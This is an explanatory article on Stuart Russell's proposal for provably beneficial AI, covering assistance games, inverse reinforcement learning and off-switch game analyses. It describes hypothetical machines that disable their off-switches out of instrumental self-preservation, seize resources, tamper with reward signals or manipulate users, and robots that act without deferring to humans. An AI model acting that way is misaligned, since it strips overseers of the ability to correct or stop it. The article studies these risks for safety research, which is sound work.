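# Stuart Russell's Essay "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence"

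## The essay and the danger it starts from

"Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is an essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell asks whether superintelligent machines would endanger humanity in the long run, and what researchers could do about it. He traces the danger to how the field designs machines, and proposes instead building machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. A machine is "provably beneficial" if a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with it than without it.

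The essay appeared in *The Next Step: Exponential Life*, a collection by twenty experts on where technology is heading. The book is the ninth in an annual series from the Spanish bank BBVA and is free to download in English and Spanish, according to BBVA's launch notice, *Francisco González*. In the same volume, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that emulations of human brains will dominate the world, the astronomer Martin Rees foresees genetically enhanced humans living beyond Earth, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi foresees a "fourth revolution" in how societies organise themselves. Dory Gascueña summarises Russell's thesis as "Yes to artificial intelligence, but only if it is to our advantage" in OpenMind's *Essential*, a guide to the book dated 8 February 2017. Citations date the essay to 2016 or 2017, and a bookseller's listing, Wordery's *The Next Step* (2017), dates the paperback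 to 29 March 2017.

This account of the essay's contents relies on two sets of slides, not on the essay's own text. Rose-Hulman's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the essay for a class. *Provably Beneficial AI* contains Russell's slides for a January 2017 talk on the same argument.

### The standard model

The argument begins with a definition of intelligence. Early AI researchers tried to imitate human behaviour and logical reasoning, but the field later settled on the rational agent. An agent is anything that perceives and acts. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that this includes corporations and thermostats. An agent's objective is the result its actions are directed toward, and the agent is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve that objective.

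A utility function makes "objective" exact. It gives each state of the world *s* a number, U(s), for how desirable that state is. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent weighs each possible result by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

summed over every state that might follow, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest total. An action that leads half the time to a state worth 10, and otherwise to a state worth 0, has an expected utility of 5. It loses to an action that leads for certain to a state worth 6. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how general this picture is. If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions of consistency (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), one can describe that agent as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

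Nobody could write out U for every state of the world, but a reward function is shorter. R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to a single step, from state *s* by action *a* to state *s′*, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In backgammon, the reward might be 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other move, even though the value of a position halfway through the game is complicated. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning good behaviour from such rewards. The machine tries actions, observes the results, and revises its estimates of each state's value.

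In what Russell calls the standard model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Control theorists do the same when they minimise a cost function, and statisticians when they minimise a loss. Russell pointed out in his talk that in all these disciplines the objective comes from outside the theory. AI researchers have studied how to achieve objectives and left the choice of objective to whoever uses the machine.

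### How a badly stated objective becomes dangerous

People are bad at stating what they want. Russell's example in the essay is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives a household example. An owner who wants a clean floor might ask a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

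Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the mechanism behind such stories. If the outcome depends on *n* variables and the stated objective includes only *k* of them, an optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Because the objective gives those variables no value, the optimiser would accept any sacrifice in them for even a small gain in the *k*. A driverless taxi whose only objective is a short journey has no reason to slow down for its passenger's comfort or for pedestrians.

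Russell sees the same fault in software already in wide use. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which typically maximise clicks. Such an algorithm can get more clicks by shifting a user towards tastes that are easier to predict than by matching its recommendations to the user's existing tastes. Russell writes that this effect may be contributing to polarisation.

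The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had drawn the general lesson decades earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He discussed checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of training. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot interfere with, we need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want. Russell quotes this in a shortened form that omits Wiener's reason for the condition. Wiener thought we might be unable to interfere because the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to find out in time. By that reasoning,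 a slow machine with a bad purpose would be only a nuisance, because someone would notice and stop it.

Russell next argues that a machine with a fixed objective has reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not, and there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, the small delay leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure, so its expected utility is 0.99. A machine that maximises expected utility therefore disables the switch, even if it has no fear of death or will to live. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, credits Russell with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine also has reason to acquire money and computing power, since more of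 either improves the odds of achieving almost any goal. This behaviour would be welcome if the objective matched human wishes exactly, but otherwise it makes the mistake harder to correct.

The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker reject this step. LeCun holds that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, and Pinker argues that those who fear a takeover are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that nobody has to build it in, because staying on is a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in. The coffee arithmetic supports Russell's reply for a machine that maximises a fixed objective, but only if the machine can model its own switch and act on it, which a chess program cannot. The gain from doing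 so must also outweigh the loss. Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that researchers still needed to learn when acquiring resources is the best strategy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a year later that the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments.

### The case for not worrying

Many AI researchers thought this line of reasoning was a distraction, and they had grounds. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, claimed that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind. Decades later, they still could not. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines might design ever better machines and leave people far behind.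 *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects some three dozen objections to worrying about AI, building partly on the list in Russell's essay. Yampolskiy opposes the sceptics but grants that earlier ones improved the field by making its forecasts more modest.

The boldest objection is that human-level AI is impossible. Its defenders could point out in 2016 that nobody had a design for such a machine, and that every impressive system did only one thing well. A report from AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of the field, called superhuman robots probably not "even possible". Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, yet survive only because we allow it. To the broader claim of impossibility, he replies that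 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day. This is weak evidence, since it is one case and Simon and Newell are a case on the other side. Russell makes a better reply when he asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. A modest research effort is also justified as long as the probability is not negligible, much as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

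A more moderate sceptic accepts that the danger is possible but denies that it is urgent. Andrew Ng, another leading machine-learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The strongest form of this objection is that safety work on machines nobody can yet describe will probably fit the wrong machines, and will take people away from dealing with present harms. Russell asks in return what we would do about an asteroid due to strike in 2066. When to start depends on the date of impact and how long the remedy takes, and we know neither for AI. The comparison slightly favours his side, because astronomers can compute an asteroid's orbit, while the design of AI may change before the danger arrives. His reworking of Ng's image is closer to the facts, since in it we are already spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

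Both objections look weaker now. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites a much later median date of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters surveyed that spring. LEAP set a strict test, requiring AI to outdo the top tenth of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. That is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though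 eighteen months of forecasting errors cannot settle a date decades away. Disagreement about the year does not support the claim that superintelligent AI is impossible. Nor does a median of 2050 show that it is too soon to start, since it leaves twenty-four years for work of unknown length.

Perhaps the most common reply Russell hears from colleagues is that we could just switch the machine off. Turing (1951) considered this in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk. Even if we kept thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, we should as a species feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He does not seem to have trusted the switch, since he told an audience in Manchester the same year to expect machines to take control at some stage. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will already have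 thought of the switch, so we can no more just turn it off than we can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares. This applies to a machine that plans better than its owners. People can switch off a weaker one if they realise in time that they need to, but Wiener worried that they might not. Russell proposes keeping the switch and designing the machine so that it has a reason to let people use it.

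Others expect teams of people and machines to take care of the problem, because a human partner would see what the machine is doing and correct misunderstandings before they grow into disasters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks supports this view by arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing trouble for people. Russell accepts that it might understand this. But a machine with a fixed objective acts on that objective, and understanding what people mind does not make it part of the objective. His one-line reply in the talk is therefore that misaligned values preclude teamwork. A team needs a common goal, and the standard model fails to secure one.

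The last objection accepts the danger but holds that nothing can be done about it, because nobody can control research when knowledge spreads, rivals compete, and the potential gains are enormous. Russell replied in 2017 that we do control research when we choose to, since we do not genetically engineer humans. This precedent is encouraging but not closely comparable, because few industries depended on human genetic engineering. Russell sounded less sure five years later in *If We Succeed*, where he called the momentum behind AI apparently "unstoppable" and doubted that anyone could enforce safe designs on malicious actors, given how poorly the world has dealt with malware. Researchers may be more willing to accept limits than the objection assumes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured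 slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though they would still need to coordinate. But Russell's remedy does not require research to stop, because he wants researchers to build a different kind of machine.

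## Russell's proposal: machines that learn what people want

In his January 2017 talk, Russell set out the new design in three principles. The robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values. It is initially uncertain what those values are. Its best evidence about them is what people do. Russell had published nearly the same list seven months earlier in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he also said that the robot may never become completely certain.

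Russell uses "values" to mean simply whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, as he explained in a TED talk that April, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. A robot built on these principles has an objective but no purpose of its own, not even survival, which breaks with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must protect its own existence. Russell rejected the idea of avoiding the Midas problem by giving machines no explicit goals, replying that we need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel.

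Russell's design is unusual because the machine is uncertain about its objective. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but most still treated the objective as known. Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this does no harm if the machine can never learn more about the objective, because the best it can do then is maximise the average of the objectives it considers possible. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants coffee and a 40 per cent chance that the owner wants tea, and the right drink is worth 1. If the robot cannot find out, it makes coffee for an expected value of 0.6, just like a robot with a fixed objective that values coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.4. If it can ask, and the delay reduces the value by 0.1, the expected value rises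 to 0.9, but the robot with the fixed objective has no reason to ask.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Russell already had a method for learning values from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL infers the reward function that a person or animal is pursuing from its behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Russell proposed IRL in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL is attractive because a reward function can be a short explanation of complicated behaviour. A robot that copied the movements of someone making coffee would fail in a different kitchen, but a robot that had inferred that the person wants coffee could look for another way to make it.

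Behaviour never settles the reward function completely. If every outcome were worth zero, any behaviour at all would be optimal, so that hypothesis fits whatever the robot sees. Researchers therefore usually have the robot assign probabilities to reward functions and revise them with Bayes' rule. This requires a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the common one, in which people probably choose what is best for them but sometimes slip:

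P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of that choice).

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: coffee is worth 1 to its owner and tea 0, or the reverse. With β = 1, an owner who prefers coffee chooses it with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 per cent. Seeing the owner choose coffee once therefore raises the probability of the coffee hypothesis from 50 to 73 per cent, and seeing it five times in a row raises it above 99 per cent. With β = 0, the owner chooses at random, so the robot learns nothing from the choices.

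In the mid-2010s some people imagined solving the whole problem this way. Lawrence Chan, a former intern at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, recalls in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the plan was to run IRL on a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train a machine to maximise the resulting reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, pointed out two flaws in this plan.

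A robot should not adopt a person's reward function as its own. If it did, it might learn from human behaviour to want coffee for itself. This is easy to avoid by giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, and having it use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) only to find out what that involves. In a short essay for the online forum Edge, Russell joked that a robot with an English owner would learn the desirability of tea "in all circumstances", without coming to desire tea. The same approach keeps the robot from copying much bad behaviour. Russell's example in the TED talk is a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A robot that understood this would help with the school and take no bribes. However, it would have to separate the motive from the means, and observed behaviour is not labelled with that distinction.

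IRL's other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that it assumes the robot is watching an expert who does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were there to learn. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and says what to do if someone has left the pot on the hot plate. A good pupil also asks questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does, and may try making a cup even if the first results are undrinkable. IRL allows for none of this because it treats the robot as a passive observer.

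### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put the human and the robot into a single game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell later renamed it the assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, in a world with a state *s*. A parameter θ determines what the human wants. Chance draws θ at the start from a probability distribution that both players know, and only the human sees the result. In each round both players observe the state and choose their actions, *a*ᴴ for the human and *a*ᴿ for the robot. Both receive the same reward,

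R(s, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

and each sees what the other did. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions, and the next round begins. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that together earn the highest expected total.

These rules don't mention teaching or learning, but the human teaches and the robot asks questions because a better-informed robot gets better results for both of them. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but an employee has their own interests, so the employer must design incentives around them. The robot in the assistance game has no interests apart from the human's, so problems between the two can come only from what the robot doesn't know.

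Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may need to take account of everything that has happened so far. Assistance games are much easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game reduces to a decision problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who cannot see θ and gives each player a rule to follow. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the values of θ.

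This result describes the best the two players could do if they had agreed on their policies in advance. The paper concedes that programming a person to follow such a policy is "clearly infeasible", so a real robot would have to work out how its particular human communicates. The basic game also assumes that the human knows θ, although people often discover what they like only by trying it.

### Paperclips and staples

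An example from the paper shows why an expert demonstration can be the wrong lesson. A human wants paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, it treats every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose the human acts as an expert and makes the more valuable pair. She makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, so when she does, the robot can infer only that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. If it will get no more evidence, the robot should act on the average of that range, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

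Now suppose θ is 0.49. The human is almost indifferent, and 90 staples are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She can get the mixed batch by making one of each herself, since the robot will take this to mean that θ is 0.5. This lowers the value of her own two items from 1.02 to 1 but raises the value of the robot's batch by 4.1.

The same comparison gives the full range of preferences for which she does better by teaching. If she makes one of each, the total is 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. If she makes two staples, the total is 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92. If she makes two paperclips, the total is 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ is below 51/92. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. An expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The arrangement is stable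 because the robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows she teaches this way. It is also nearly ideal, because a robot that could observe θ directly would make the mixed batch when θ is between 0.444 and 0.556.

Teaching helps only a little in this game. It changes the outcome for about one preference in nine and, averaged over all preferences, adds 0.27 to a total of 69. The example is still enough to prove the paper's theorem, which is only that in some games expert demonstration is not the best response to a robot running IRL. The practical warning is that experienced users will depart from what an IRL system assumes about them because they are trying to help it.

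Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger problem, a simulated robot navigating a grid. Three or ten numbers, depending on the version, determined how much each area of the grid was worth. In the first half of each run the "human", itself a program, steered the robot. In the second half the robot started from a random place and acted on what it had inferred. The researchers drew 500 random reward settings for each version and compared two demonstrations on each. The expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. The teaching demonstration gave up some reward to visit other valuable areas as well. Robots taught this way lost less reward and inferred a more accurate reward function, and the difference was highly significant on all three measures. In a follow-up, teaching worked best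 when the robot assumed its human was fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfection could not tell many reward functions apart because they predicted the same path. The experiment supports the theory's claim about what an ideal teacher would do, but it could not show whether people teach this way, since no people took part and the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was using.

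### Rewards as evidence

Russell's principles also change what a reward is. In standard reinforcement learning, the machine tries to maximise the signal it receives, so a sufficiently capable machine has reason to seize control of whatever produces the signal. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode and forgot to eat and sleep. If a person supplies the signal, the machine has reason to manipulate that person. Rose-Hulman's class summary lists this among the essay's objections to standard reinforcement learning, along with people's difficulty in assigning the right number to an outcome.

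Russell answers that the theory confuses the reward signal with the reward itself. When someone presses a button to reward a robot, the press is a human action that "provides information not reward", as Russell (2017) put it in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. The true reward is how well things are going for the person, which the robot never observes directly.

A simple case shows why this removes the motive for seizing the signal. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. Fetching the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the robot rewires the button so that it always signals approval, the button can't tell it what the owner wants, and whatever it fetches is worth 0 on average. If it leaves the button alone, it can learn which one the owner wants and earn 1. A standard learner would rewire the button, because its goal is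 the signal itself.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed a similar world, in which the user wants diamonds but the robot's program at first rewards rocks by mistake. The robot can visit the user, who will correct the program, or step on a square that changes the program directly. The best strategy for a standard learner is to make the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. A robot that treats the user's input as evidence about the intended reward visits the user as soon as possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that the only reason such a robot can have for influencing the user's input is to make it more informative. The proof assumes that the input has no side effects on the world, that it carries information only about the intended reward, and that the reward does not depend on the input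 itself.

The result leaves some dangers in place. As Everitt and colleagues note, a robot that wants more information might interrogate its user by force. The designer must also specify in advance how feedback relates to values, and a model that treats all feedback as a person's sensible choice does not describe feedback that the robot has corrupted. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, add that a machine may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased us, and that no observation can refute this. Russell's remedy therefore depends on the machine assuming from the start that the signal stands for something else, because it cannot learn this from experience.

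An engineer's reward function is also evidence of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell also co-authored, describes an engineer who designs a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and, where possible, to keep off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally drives straight through it. The paper's robot instead infers that she chose the function because it worked in the places she had in mind, none of which contained lava. A function that penalises lava would have worked equally well there, so she may have meant that one. Combined with cautious planning, this reasoning led the simulated robot around the lava. In the same way, the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again would treat its owner's instruction as evidence that the owner wants a clean floor.

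If people's behaviour is evidence of what they want, so is much of the world around them, because their behaviour has shaped it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a place that people can reach by a paved path or by crossing a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, a robot can infer that people have been avoiding it, even if the robot has never seen them do so.

### What "provably" means

The word "provably" refers to a research programme that Russell outlined in the January talk. Researchers define a formal problem, F, and assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well. They then try to prove that people are better off with the machine than without it. After that they make F more realistic, step by step. Assuming a perfect solver strengthens the plan because any resulting proof does not depend on the machine's limitations, and so would not fail when the machine improves. Under the standard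 model, by contrast, a better optimiser does more damage if its objective is wrong.

In January 2017 Russell still called the theorem "desired". In April he told his TED audience that he could prove it for a very simple case where a person may switch the robot off. He later stated a more general result in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about the support and bias of its prior (the probabilities it starts with). He credits this result to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but that paper's main text contains no such theorem.

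If the robot can always choose to do nothing and its probabilities are accurate, it will act only when the human can expect to gain, so on average the human does not lose. This proof protects people only as far as its assumptions hold. The support of the prior, which is the set of reward functions the robot considers possible, must include the true one. Otherwise the true one has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever the person does. The prior must also be free of bias, a systematic error in the starting probabilities that could lead the robot to expect gains that are not there. Even then, a person with unusual tastes might have been better off without the robot, because the result holds only on average. Engineers can use a proof of this kind to identify what they need to check.

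Progress towards realistic assumptions has been slow. Nine years after the original paper, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues wrote in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026).

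### Reasons for optimism

Russell nevertheless expected machines to learn enough about human values to be safe, partly because there is so much evidence to learn from. Nearly everything people have written or filmed is about people doing things and other people reacting, and the reactions show what people mind. When a questioner brought up machines reading literature, Russell acknowledged that the record is skewed because books pay too much attention to kings, princes and elite white men. A machine would have to correct for that, as it would for any unreliable source. In the Edge essay, he added that machines could share what they learned about the values people have in common, and that learning values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

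This prediction has held up well. Chan recalls that by 2022, language models trained on internet text could imitate human writing competently, and some people proposed asking a model to predict what humans want and then training it to pursue the answer. But Russell's reply to Rodney Brooks also applies to this proposal. A machine can learn what people value from plentiful evidence without having the goal of realizing those values, which the first principle is meant to supply.

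His other reason is commercial, since machines will need to understand human values long before they are superintelligent, and companies will lose money if they do not. Russell imagines a domestic robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and notices the cat. If the robot has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, it could cook the cat, and the news coverage would destroy the domestic robot industry. He expected this to turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector", as he wrote in *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry* in Time magazine.

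The cat example is convincing because the harm is immediate and obvious, and everyone knows whose robot caused it. Russell's social media example suggests that commercial incentives can also work against safety. If an algorithm gradually makes its users more predictable, few of them will notice, the cause is hard to prove, and the company earns more from their clicks in the meantime. Commercial incentives will probably lead companies to build robots that don't harm the cat, but they protect much less against harms that customers cannot see or that fall on someone else.

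## Would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

A machine that is still learning what people want will sometimes get it wrong, and people then need to be able to stop it. Russell argues that the machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to let them. His critics answer that the machine loses this reason when people most need to stop it. Both arguments follow from their assumptions, so the dispute is about which assumptions a real machine would satisfy.

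### The off-switch game

Russell's case rests on a small model he published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot considers a single action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0. The robot's payoff is always the same as the human's.

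Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then pays U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be lower than the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. A robot that faces a rational human therefore never loses by waiting. The amount it gains is

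Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]).

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching itself off, which comes from the good actions the human allows. The second is the advantage of waiting over acting at once, which comes from the bad actions she blocks. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both terms are above zero and waiting is strictly the best choice.

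Suppose an action is worth +50 with probability 0.7 and −50 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20 on average. Waiting yields 0.7 × 50 = 35, because the human blocks the action when it is worth −50, so the robot gains an average of 15 by leaving the switch alone.

The coffee robot had the opposite incentive because it treated the switch as a hazard. If a human's decision to press the switch were as unrelated to U as a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than the best alternative. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason to wait only if it also believes it can learn something from people's decisions about what is good for them.

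The theorem still holds when the robot is confident, but the gain from asking first becomes very small. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of Rob, a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so almost any drawback to asking would outweigh the gain.

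### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes make the wrong decision. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula for the value of waiting when the human errs with a given probability. In the example above, if she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting yields

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 50 − 0.3 × *e* × 50 = 35 − 50*e*.

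Acting at once still yields 20, so the robot stops deferring when *e* passes 0.3. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 45 and waiting yields 47.5 − 50*e*, so it stops deferring when *e* passes 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. But the same rule means that a robot defers less as it learns more, unless people become more reliable too.

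Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors used a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ measures how sharply this probability changes with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were random. The robot therefore defers only if it is unsure and the human's decisions reflect what is good for her.

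The paper warns against making a robot as unsure as possible to secure its deference, because a robot with no idea what its user wants cannot tell which action to propose. In the team's simulation of a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

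Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, repeated the analysis with a robot that learns from a record of the human's choices. They proved that when the human is fallible, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. In 1,000 simulated games, each with thirty error-prone choices to learn from, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and rough methods of tracking it led to nearly the same decisions as accurate ones. Benavoli and colleagues also found that when developers collect such data by making people choose between two answers they cannot really compare, those people may choose differently the next time. A robot will treat the inconsistency as unreliability and defer to them less.

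Neth points out that even if Alice always answers correctly, the robot may also mishear her, because a noisy channel might turn her "no" into a "yes". With the range of −10 to 90, if the channel reverses her answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, while booking without asking is worth 40. An error rate of about one in eighty is therefore enough to make Rob book without asking.

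Neth's other objection is that a robot might not value learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. But a robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it might be misleading, and exact Bayesian updating is often too hard to compute. The objection does not apply to the simple game with a rational human, because waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U turns out to be, and the human makes the decision, so the robot has nothing to work out. It matters when the robot has to interpret an answer and decide what to do next, as an assistant on a long task would.

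### When the robot knows things the human does not

A human who never errs may still lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the co-authors, studied this case. In their example a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the robot knows which one. These are the payoffs for running the code:

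| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human and robot do better if the robot runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. A robot whose goal is the best outcome for a perfectly rational human therefore sometimes acts without asking her.

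Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always defer to the human if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less, though both look like sensible remedies. The human still gains on average from the robot's independence in these games, so the result casts doubt on whether the robot will defer, but not on whether it is beneficial. However, she can't tell whether a robot is bypassing her because it knows more or because its model is wrong.

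### An error that evidence cannot correct

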